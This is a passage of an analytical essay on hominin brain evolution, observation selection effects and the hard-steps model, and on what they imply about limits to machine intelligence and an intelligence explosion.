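This is more than twice the drift in a population of 10,000. Selection causes all of it, yet an unbiased random walk would describe it well. About one lineage in 45 would triple its brain size, even though larger brains had no advantage on average over the whole period. Ruling out drift therefore wouldn't show whether selection consistently favoured larger brains.

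Comparisons with living apes cover a longer period. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* (Gómez-Robles, Drennan and colleagues, 2025) maps 1,475 points on the skulls of humans, great apes and gibbons. They simulated evolution at the same rate on every branch of the family tree and compared the results with the real skulls. The human branch had changed about twice as much as expected, while most gibbon branches had changed less than half as much as expected. The researchers take this as a sign of selection on the human branch. But their expected rate is an average for the whole family, and without fossils they cannot tell when the change happened. The braincase can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to thinking. The back of the skull changed even more in male gorillas than in men, because male gorillas evolved large bony crests.

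Hubbe and Harvati suggest that the important question is what had held brains back. For much of the time, selection may have kept brains from growing because they needed too much energy. When hominins began to eat more meat and to cook, this restriction would have relaxed, and brains could vary more. This account fits the long pauses in Gingerich's series, and it supports the objection that easier access to energy, rather than better neural software, made larger brains worth having.

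### Larger brains as a by-product

Even a steady trend would not prove that selection favoured larger brains. In the computer model that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe, brains triple in size although the number of offspring depends directly only on ripening egg follicles. The model follows a female as she grows, and her genes determine how much energy goes to her brain, her follicles and the rest of her body at each age. Energy used for the brain cannot go to follicles, but a larger brain lets her learn more skills, which bring in more food. If the extra food provides more energy than the brain tissue uses, she can end up with both a larger brain and more follicles.

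When this happens, mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles, and selection for follicles enlarges the brain as well:

change in brain size = genetic covariance of brain size and follicles × selection on follicles

With both traits measured in standard deviations, a covariance of 0.2 and a selection strength of 0.0005 give a growth of 0.0001 per generation, the rate in the earlier example. If the model starts with ancestors whose genes give them small bodies, the covariance is negative and their brains shrink drastically.

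In the model, two changes take brains from australopith size to ours. The first is that females spend more of their time getting food alone, relying on their own skills. Cooperation makes brains smaller because a partner's skills can replace one's own. In the settings that reproduce *Homo sapiens*, people spend 60 percent of their foraging effort on solitary problems, 30 percent on working with a partner, and 10 percent on competition between groups. For Neanderthals, the shares are 80 percent alone and 20 percent with a partner, which gives them larger brains.

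The other change is that the returns of learning, which diminish in every version of the model, start to diminish more weakly. When they diminish strongly, a female soon gets nearly all the food that skill can bring her, so more brain tissue would take energy from her follicles and bring little back. With weakly diminishing returns, what she learns later in life still adds a good deal of food, so a larger brain can continue to make up for the energy it uses. Cumulative culture could have this effect, because it gives an already skilled person more to learn. In the model, this change has to happen after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, which roughly matches the timing of the earliest stone-tool evidence for cumulative culture and the second period of brain growth.

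The match is encouraging but does not confirm the explanation. The model represents culture only as the shape of a curve, and the modellers chose the time shares that best reproduced each species' adult brain and body sizes, so matching those sizes is a weak test. The speed at which brain size evolved is a better test, and the model does less well on it. When its steps are roughly converted into years, *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their full brain size within about 1.1 million years of starting at the size of *Homo habilis*, much sooner than the fossils show.

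The word "by-product" can also mislead. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles distinguish direct selection, which acts on a trait itself, from total selection, which includes its effects through other traits. Their assumptions rule out direct selection on brain size, but total selection on it is usually positive early in the model's history, when a larger brain leads to more offspring through its effects on skill and food. Similarly, a breeder who selects cows only for their milk would also favour better digestion without measuring it. Total selection is the relevant measure of whether intelligence was useful to hominins.

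Later in the model, total selection on brain size becomes slightly negative, meaning that a somewhat smaller brain would lead to more offspring. The smaller brain does not evolve, however, because the genes that control growth cannot change the brain without changing other tissues. This is another way brain growth can stop without any limit on intelligence.

Some genetic evidence fits the connection between brains and fertility. Many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis, and genes associated with skull shape are especially active in the female reproductive system. But a gene can be active in two organs without having caused them to evolve together.

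### What the strength of selection says about intelligence

Selection for larger brains probably became stronger in later hominins, or at least met less resistance. Three findings support this: Puschel and colleagues find faster growth in later species, models with accelerating growth fit better, and growth resumed after Gingerich's second pause. None is conclusive, and all three use many of the same fossils.

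This is only net selection, which is what remains after the drawbacks of a larger brain have cancelled most of its benefits. In the worked example, net selection averaged about 0.00018 standard deviations per generation. Suppose that the benefits of a larger brain alone would have produced selection of 0.05, and that its need for food produced selection of 0.04982 in the opposite direction. If food then became slightly easier to get and the opposing selection fell by 1 percent, net selection would rise to about 0.00068. Brains would grow almost four times as fast, although intelligence was no more useful than before. We therefore can't conclude from weak net selection that intelligence mattered little, or from an increase in net selection that intelligence began to matter more.

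Yudkowsky's argument from the timing of the stages is less secure if selection grew stronger over time. If two stages lasted equally long and raised intelligence by the same amount, but net selection per generation was twice as strong in the later stage, then each unit of selection raised intelligence half as much in that stage as in the earlier one.

We can't tell from the growth of the brain whether later increases in size added more intelligence than earlier ones. By the breeder's equation, the total selection needed for a given increase in brain size is that increase divided by the heritability, which measures how strongly children resemble their parents in brain size. A doubling is about 7 standard deviations, so with a heritability of 0.5 it takes a total of 14 standard deviations of selection, whether it happens in 100,000 years or two million. The total would be the same if the second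 doubling had added ten times as much intelligence as the first, or a tenth as much. To measure the cognitive return, we would have to know what problems hominins with brains of different sizes could solve.

The skulls also don't show which abilities led to more offspring. Roseman and Auerbach write that the evidence for selection doesn't give even "a wisp of a clue" about the conditions of life that caused it. They suspect that selection acted on something other than brain size, but they know of no way to test this.

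## Does the fact that we exist to ask distort the evidence?

All of these arguments start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence on Earth. Life may have begun on countless other planets without becoming intelligent, but anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. That would be true whether intelligence evolves on half of all planets with life or on one in a billion billion. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

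In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we should expect to live on a planet without it, so the sonar of bats is good evidence that it is not extremely hard. We can't reason about intelligence this way, because no one on a planet without intelligence could notice that it was missing.

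The effect could distort Yudkowsky's evidence in two ways. Human intelligence may have required a very rare stroke of luck. The steady pace of hominin evolution may also have been luck, if progress slowed to a halt on most planets that had something like australopiths and ours was an exception.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe two extremes. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human minds, and most planets with life get there. In the other, only one such planet in 10^1000 does. Every civilization in either case would look back on a history that had worked out. (The second case assumes an enormous universe. If only a thousand planets had life, odds that bad would make it almost impossible for anybody to exist, so our existence would count heavily against them.)

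### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

What we can infer depends on which rule we use, and philosophers still dispute the choice. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group you belong to, such as everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that your number is 10 or lower, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has such a number after heads but only one person in a hundred does after tails.

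The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so it starts out 100 times as likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

The two rules give very different answers about evolution. Under self-sampling, you are a random pick from all intelligent beings that evolved. You were certain to come from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that you do is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Under the same rule, though, finding sonar on Earth is evidence of how often sonar evolves on planets with observers. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 percent of these planets or on all of them. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

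Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not very hard to evolve, because the easy case has 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us as the hard case. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false.

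The rule does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because we appeared 4.5 billion years after Earth formed and see no sign of other civilizations. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilizations would appear as late as ours did, and an earlier one might have settled Earth before humans could evolve.

Few people accept everything that follows from self-indication. Under this rule, anyone who gives even a tiny chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that the rule would favour any bizarre theory with enough observers, such as one in which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes". Those who reject the rule for such reasons have to look for evidence that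 the selection effect does not distort.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Some of that evidence comes from other clever animals. The selection effect guarantees that everything human intelligence required evolved at least once, among our ancestors or in the living world they depended on, but not that anything evolved a second time in a separate lineage.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

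If such minds were extremely unlikely to evolve from worms, a second lineage would almost never have evolved them. If it took ten trillion years on average, a given lineage would have about a one in 18,000 chance of doing it within 560 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that a transition that happened twice independently cannot be extremely rare.

But these lineages may owe some of their intelligence to the same stroke of luck. Nervous systems evolved before the lineages separated, and their common ancestor may have had an unusual kind of wiring that could grow into a large brain. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, inherited from a common ancestor. Octopus or crow intelligence may also be a dead end. For comparison, a chess program can beat any human at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general thinker just by extending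 it.

These animals also don't show that the rest of the way to human intelligence was easy, since none of them completed it. The lack of a second human-level species doesn't prove it was hard, because the first species to reach that level could take over the way of life that would have rewarded the next one, as humans may have done to other hominins. Shulman therefore leaves three possibilities open: evolving from the common ancestor to humans was fairly easy, there was a hard step between animals like crows and humans, or the lucky step came earlier, in the wiring of the common ancestor's brain.

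### Why hard locks take equally long

The dates of the main events in evolution provide a second kind of evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth was within a factor of two of the Sun's total lifetime. He could think of no reason why the two should be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it tends to evolve late on the few planets where it does.

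Carter attributed the delay to a small number of hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting times are longer than a planet stays habitable. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time".

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) found that hard steps should take similar amounts of time on planets that complete them all, however hard each step is. In his example, quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, people have one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five. One such person might have taken 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The last three times are almost the same, although the fifth lock is 100 times as hard as the third. Even a lock that takes a million years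 on average would open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

This happens because a very hard lock is about as likely to open in the first minute as in the last. Making it ten times harder makes success about ten times rarer, but it doesn't change when the lock opens in the runs that succeed. If n hard steps all happen within a period T, their dates are like n points scattered at random over it. They divide it into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1), and

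chance that a given gap is longer than x = (1 − x/T)^n

The last gap is the habitable time left after the final hard step. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, which is the average gap if there are four hard steps. Four is also Watson's (2008) best guess. With seven hard steps, the chance of having at least that much time left is 0.8^7, or 21 percent. With a hundred, it is about one in five billion.

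If our ancestors had needed a long series of lucky improvements, we should have appeared just before the end of Earth's habitable period, but we appeared with about a fifth of it left. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects could not have sped up the evolution of intelligence evenly over the last few billion years. This rules out one version of the objection to Yudkowsky's argument, which is based on the pace of hominin evolution. They note that something other than the Sun might have ended the habitable period sooner. In that case less time was left, and the timing of our appearance would be consistent with more lucky improvements.

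### When the clock started

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky uses this model to argue that the road from chimpanzee-level minds to humans did not contain a hard step. Suppose there were five hard steps and five billion years. The chance that a given one took less than seven million years, roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is

1 − (1 − 7/5,000)^5 ≈ 0.7 percent

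He concludes that this part of evolution was apparently "smooth sailing" for natural selection. He thinks a hard step between mice and humans is improbable but not quite impossible, and one between spiders and lizards is more plausible.

The wait for a hard step begins as soon as the step becomes possible, but the calculation assumes that the wait for human intelligence began when the two lineages separated. If any large-brained mammal could have taken the step, the wait began long before there were hominins. Whichever species finally took it would have had some close relative, so we can't infer the length of the wait from the date when the two separated.

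The table gives the same calculation for other starting points. Shulman's slides provide the dates for primates and mammals.

| The wait began with | Million years ago | Chance that a given hard step is this quick |
|---|---|---|
| The split from chimpanzees | 7 | 0.7% |
| Ancestors with minds like a mouse's | 50 | 5% |
| The first primates | 55–85 | 5–8% |
| The first mammals | 280 | 25% |
| The common ancestor with octopuses | 560 | 45% |

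The model does give strong evidence against two hard steps since the chimpanzee split. If the last hard step produced humans, it had to be recent, because we are looking back from just after it. But it would be a strange coincidence if the step before it had also happened in the last seven million years. Shulman and Bostrom therefore claim only that at most one hard step happened in that time. Carter's first list of candidates included "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

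Language is one candidate for such a breakthrough. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention the theory that human language depends on an ability to combine two items into a set, and then combine that set with more items. If this ability required several gene variants that were useless separately, selection could not have favoured them one at a time, and our ancestors would have had to acquire them all by chance. Other researchers think selection improved language gradually, as it improved the eye.

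Brain growth is a worse candidate for an improbable step. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* probably evolved larger brains separately after their lineages split, and our existence guarantees only that it happened in our own lineage. But this evidence covers only the last part of the growth, and brains of similar size may not have had similar abilities.

Yudkowsky looks in the fossil record for a later stage of hominin evolution that took much longer than an earlier one. He could easily miss a single hard step among hominins this way. The long wait for that step would have taken place among other animals and on other planets, so the hominin record could look smooth.

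### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether evolution needed such luck. They think conditions on Earth explain the long delay, for which Carter could think of no reason. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least about 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen to live permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history so far had passed.

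If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the period in which people could live here lasts about 1.4 billion years, and we appeared less than a third of the way through it. Carter's argument that we arrived suspiciously late would then be much weaker.

Supporters of the hard-steps model also point out that the supposed steps, such as the origin of complex cells, each seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. A transition may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out without leaving recognisable fossils. Or the first lineage to make the transition may have prevented others from following by outcompeting them or changing the environment. They suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved more than once among hominins, of which only our species survives.

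Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise in oxygen to have been likely, since an unlikely rise would itself be a geological hard step. A telescope survey of other planets may help to test this, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare if either the chemistry that produces oxygen or its build-up is a hard step. The survey would not show how easily intelligence evolves once oxygen is present.

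Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already included oxygen in a hard-steps model. In one version, intelligence could not evolve until oxygen was plentiful and vertebrates had reached land. This made short waiting times more likely, but the model still put over 60 percent probability on intelligent life having had less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving.

That result depends heavily on what they assumed. They gave equal weight to each tenfold increase in the average wait, up to ten billion billion years. Fossil dates are evidence against very short waits, but they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as a wait of a billion trillion. So the probability of extreme rarity comes mostly from the longest wait they allowed. In their three-step model without the oxygen condition, they would have to lower that limit to about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that the chance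 of intelligent life is better than one in ten. They think a limit that low would be unreasonable, but we can't determine that from the fossil record.

### Beyond the human level

All of this concerns how hard it was to reach human intelligence. Two planets could have the same history up to the present, yet on one a slightly better brain would make people far more intelligent, while on the other no possible brain could do much better than ours. People on both planets would wonder how they evolved, and they would have the same fossils, clever birds and time left before their sun becomes too hot. Neither of the two rules for reasoning about one's own existence would help them work out which planet they were on, and nor would counting hard steps.

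Our own intelligence is also a poor guide to the highest possible level. Culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species to ask these questions will probably be only a little smarter than it needs to be to ask them, even if evolution could have produced much greater intelligence.

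## Does a limit on evolution limit machines?

Even if hominin brains stopped growing because evolution could not improve them any further, engineers might still be able to, because they search for improvements differently. Yudkowsky gives the example of a freely turning wheel, which is very efficient but which evolution has produced only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes ATP. A partial wheel is useless to an animal, and selection cannot preserve a useless part because later mutations might complete it. An engineer can picture the whole wheel, notice that it would jam, and change the design before anybody builds it.

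Yudkowsky compares how much work each further gain in intelligence takes for evolution and for engineers. He expects engineers to need less, since foresight should let them keep making steady progress where blind search gets stuck. If car makers had worked as natural selection does, he writes, every 2 percent improvement to the engine since the Model T would have had only a 4 percent chance of spreading, and would have taken a thousand generations to do so.

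This comparison leaves out one advantage of evolution, which is that it tests every change on living animals in the real world. With 10,000 breeding individuals in each of 120,000 generations, hominin evolution ran these tests over more than a billion lifetimes, and an engineer would have to pay for each one.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a hard step for evolution would probably not be a permanent barrier for engineers. Complex cells and multicellular life may both have been hard steps, yet engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts. He notes, however, that they had not built a fully self-replicating machine, and self-replication may also have been a hard step. He argues that because evolution is such a crude search process, any problem it eventually solved can't be that hard in an absolute sense, even if it took 10^100 tries.

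That last argument also assumes that the problem has clues to its solution, since foresight doesn't help without them. A lock with a random hundred-digit combination also takes about 10^100 tries, and a brilliant engineer who can only try combinations will do no better than a monkey. For intelligence there is at least one very large clue, because people can study working brains. Yudkowsky thinks writers on AI often overstate the role of copying biology, but he keeps it as a fallback in case some step turns out to be mysteriously hard.

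### Eighty years to *Homo erectus*

Yudkowsky bases a prediction about AI on the two curves. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another ninety to reach the human level. Brains took more than 500 million years to evolve as far as *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to get to us, so the first stage took roughly 300 times as long. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their neural architecture. Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and we would expect someone who could bake the cake to be able to ice it too.

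One could reply that the engineers' curve might lie below evolution's everywhere and still have a different shape. If engineers took 80 years for the first stage and 90 for the second, where evolution took 500 million and two million, they would be far faster at both even though the second took them longer. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but thinks it improbable, because it requires a specific irregularity that nobody has observed. He says the two curves are bound to differ somewhere, but we don't know where.

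I think this irregularity is more likely than Yudkowsky suggests. Machines could do arithmetic and play chess long before they could recognize a cat, while evolution produced these abilities in the opposite order. Language models then learned to write essays before robots could do most of the physical work that *Homo erectus* did every day. Yudkowsky does consider something like this, saying that if the second stage did take ninety years, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like a *Homo erectus*, as they had with chess. AI seems to have developed roughly that way, and it has had no recognizable *Homo erectus* stage from which to estimate how long the rest of its development will take.

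### Limits that a computer escapes

Several limits on hominin brains clearly don't apply to machines. Birth doesn't limit the size of a computer, and a one-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million brains at 20 watts each.

Signal speed also limits machines less than brains. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. A brain makes up for this by doing billions of things at once, but that does not help when each step depends on the result of the one before. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor in 2013 could carry out about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. At a hundred steps a second, a brain could carry out about nine million in the same time.

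Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a claim about thinking speed in another part of their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors switch billions of times a second. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person:

1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

This describes what transistors allow, and it assumes somebody has already worked out which calculations to run. It also leaves out how many transistors the machine would need.

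Engineers can also make several interdependent changes at once. A mutation that depends on another brings little advantage until the other has become common, which can take thousands of years. A software company can rewrite two parts of a program together and replace every copy overnight.

### Limits that may remain

Fast thinking is less useful to someone who is waiting for an experiment. Yudkowsky points out that doubling the speed of every astronomer's brain might not speed up astronomy, because astronomers would still have to wait for telescope time. Particle physics is similar, because accelerators take years to build. Mathematics, by contrast, depends almost entirely on how fast people think. He suggests that researchers limit progress more often than instruments do, since most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep.

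He still takes the problem seriously, and compares it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but 0.6 percent of those arrived late. The reaction could not keep growing without the late neutrons, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons that arrived promptly had averaged 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Experiments and factories could slow a self-improving AI in the same way, and it would then grow only as fast as the slowest step it needed.

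Communication is another possible limit. Kasparov beat the World Team at chess, although Yudkowsky estimates that the team had about 10^18 synapses to his 10^14. Yudkowsky blames speech, because a player who had analysed a position could not copy her understanding into a hundred other heads. AIs could do that. But computers also have to move data internally. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, writes that the graphics chips that run AI can do arithmetic a hundred to a thousand times faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. Better chip designs may reduce this gap, but signals take longer to cross any computer, or any brain, as it gets larger.

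The supply of training data may also limit machines. Cannell estimates that a person thinks at about ten tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about ten billion over a lifetime. He estimates that GPT-3 learned from about 50 lifetimes of text and GPT-4 from perhaps a thousand. So far machines have needed much more data than people do, and the amount of text people have written is limited. However, brains show that it is possible to learn from less.

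Some problems may be hard for humans and machines alike. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a machine that searched every line would need about 35 times the computing power to look one move further ahead. But good players ignore most of the lines. Kasparov considered about two moves a second and could still compete with Deep Blue, a chess computer that considered many millions. Later the program Deep Rybka 3.0 played far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second, which an ordinary computer can manage. Better software avoided most of the computation that exhaustive search would have required. Nobody knows whether it could do the same for the problem of designing better minds.

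### How much heat a thought needs

Physics does set limits that apply to brains and machines alike. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* uses this minimum to calculate that a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10^22 bits a second. In another interview for Open Philanthropy, which funds AI research, the physicist Kaplan expects computing systems to erase about one bit per operation, so 10^22 is also a rough ceiling on the brain's operations per second.

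Brains seem to be far below this ceiling. *Energetics of the brain and AI* reports a 1989 estimate by Ralph Merkle that a nerve signal uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules for each short stretch of fibre it crosses. That is about 1.7 million times Landauer's minimum. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2021, quoted by Cannell. A neuron must pump thousands of ions back across its membrane before it can fire again, and Yudkowsky put the brain's computation at "something like half a million times less efficient" than physics allows at its temperature.

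Cannell thinks this is badly wrong. Landauer's minimum is for erasing a single bit, and he says a synapse does something more like multiplying two numbers. In an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency*, he also argues that the minimum applies only to a switch so unreliable that it is wrong half the time. He estimates that a reliable bit needs about 50 times as much energy, and that multiplying two 8-bit numbers the way a synapse might takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or roughly 10^-15 joules. Merkle's signal would then use only about five times the energy Cannell thinks the multiplication requires. Nearly all of the million-fold gap depends on what we count as one operation.

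*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell, argues that physics doesn't require a computer to multiply the way a synapse does. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than the synapse's method. A computer can also recover part of the energy used to make a bit reliable. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

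Cannell answered that he had only meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to build. Computers that recover their energy may never be practical, and he says hardly anyone is working on them. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. Cannell could be right that an AI on ordinary chips won't soon think using a millionth of the energy a person does, and his critics are right that this limit would come from the chips rather than the laws of physics.

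It is also unclear how much the brain's efficiency matters here. One commenter pointed out to Cannell that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries more. Another said that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell conceded that energy would not tightly constrain the first human-level AIs, though he expected it to become a larger share of their cost. He also replied that making vastly more chips takes time and money. That might slow the growth of machine intelligence by years, but it would not stop machines at the human level.

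### When ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion without relying on brains. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts the growth that others expect after that. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad notes that a famous 1960 model similarly predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

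His most important argument is that research gets harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and those left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put far more labour and money into them. Progress per unit of research effort fell by a factor of eighteen.

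Thorstad accepts that AIs could be better than human researchers at handling large amounts of knowledge, but he says the difficulty comes from the research problems themselves, so better researchers would face it too.

This is right as far as it goes, but it leaves out that a self-improving AI would also be adding fishermen. His own figure for chips shows why this matters. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort had to grow eighteenfold to keep up the pace. For each doubling, effort had to grow by a factor of

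18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

If every doubling of a machine's ability let it supply 14 percent more research, progress at this level of difficulty would continue at a steady exponential rate. Progress would speed up if each doubling supplied more than that, and slow down if it supplied less. Diminishing returns to research therefore don't rule out an explosion by themselves. An explosion requires each doubling to add more research than some threshold, which differs between fields. The threshold would be far higher for drugs than for chips, and AI research could be closer to either.

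Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to worry about it. He thinks science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade does much more for a field than extra people do. Perhaps problems get harder about as fast as fields add people, or perhaps the most valuable discoveries have to come one after another. If the second explanation is right, a million copies of an AI researcher might add little, but a single one that thought much faster could add a great deal.

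Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of the work in a process becomes instant and the last tenth gets no faster, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. New chip factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Yudkowsky would reply that people invest in fixing whatever slows them down, so the slowest tenth doesn't stay the slowest. But he admits that new instruments take longer to build than new software.

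Another of Thorstad's objections, aimed at the philosopher David Chalmers, also applies to the hominin evidence. Chalmers argues that a more intelligent designer always makes a proportionately better machine. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than other people, yet he designed a computer when they designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example is a single point on the curve relating a designer's intelligence to the quality of the machine, and an early one, when the easy discoveries were still available. The hominin record covers a longer stretch of a different curve, but it also ends at the human level, and we can't infer from its slope up to that point where the curve bends.

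Still, he is arguing mainly about speed. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he thinks is too slow to count as the explosion others describe. Even that growth would leave people very far behind within one generation.

### Gains and computing power in AI

Yudkowsky took the fourfold growth of the hominin brain as evidence against the view that equal gains in ability always need exponentially more hardware. AI developers, however, have been using exponentially more hardware. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose linearly at best.

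Whether the chess result sounds like a fizzle depends on whether playing strength is measured by rating or by the odds of winning. Elo ratings are designed so that a player with a 400-point lead is ten times as likely to win as to lose, leaving draws aside. Suppose that doubling a program's computing power adds 60 points. Its rating then rises with the logarithm of its computing power, as in Yudkowsky's fizzle. But each doubling also multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by 10^(60/400), or about 1.4, so the odds rise roughly with the square root of computing power, which doesn't sound like a fizzle.

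The same difficulty affects scaling laws, the regular relations between the resources that go into a neural network and how well it performs. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described them for language models. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as a power of the computing used to train it:

loss = constant × (training compute)^(−α)

With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20). Thorstad points out that these gains are far weaker than the proportional gains Chalmers's argument requires. Kaplan and colleagues also found that increasing a model's size without increasing its training data creates a bottleneck.

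But a low loss matters only for what it lets a model do. A small fall in loss can separate a model that writes plausible nonsense from one that writes working programs, and we have no formula that converts loss into ability. The laws also describe a particular way of building models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they learned from, so the same compute could be put to better use. Cannell thinks the brain is evidence that other curves exist. He says that about the same compute could train a brain-sized network on a single lifetime of experience or a network a hundredth of the size on far more text. He expects the smaller network to know more facts but to be worse at handling unfamiliar problems.

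Cannell also compares the hominin step with the growth of AI. He estimates that human brains get about ten times as much training as those of other primates, because they are about three times as large and take about three times as long to grow up. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading AI models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so AI has gone through several since 2020. If Cannell is right, one increase of that size made most of the difference between apes and people.

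Epoch also combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a September 2026 data insight puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. If training compute grew fivefold in each of those years, ability seems to have risen in equal steps for equal multiples of hardware, a pattern that Yudkowsky thought hominin evolution had ruled out.

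However, the points have no natural unit. The index ranks models, and many other sets of scores would give the same ranking. In the table, we use a rise of 14 points a year and, for simplicity, attribute all of it to compute.

| How we score ability | Change in a year | How ability depends on training compute, C |
|---|---|---|
| Index points, I | 14 points more | logarithm of C |
| 2^(I/14) | twice as much | C^0.43 |
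| 10^(I/14) | ten times as much | C^1.43 |

The first two rows show diminishing returns and the third shows increasing returns, yet all three use the same models, tests and computers. To choose between them, we would need a quantity that is meaningful apart from the index, such as how much research a model gets done. The lack of such a unit also makes it hard to say whether intelligence increased more from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from the australopiths to *Homo erectus*.

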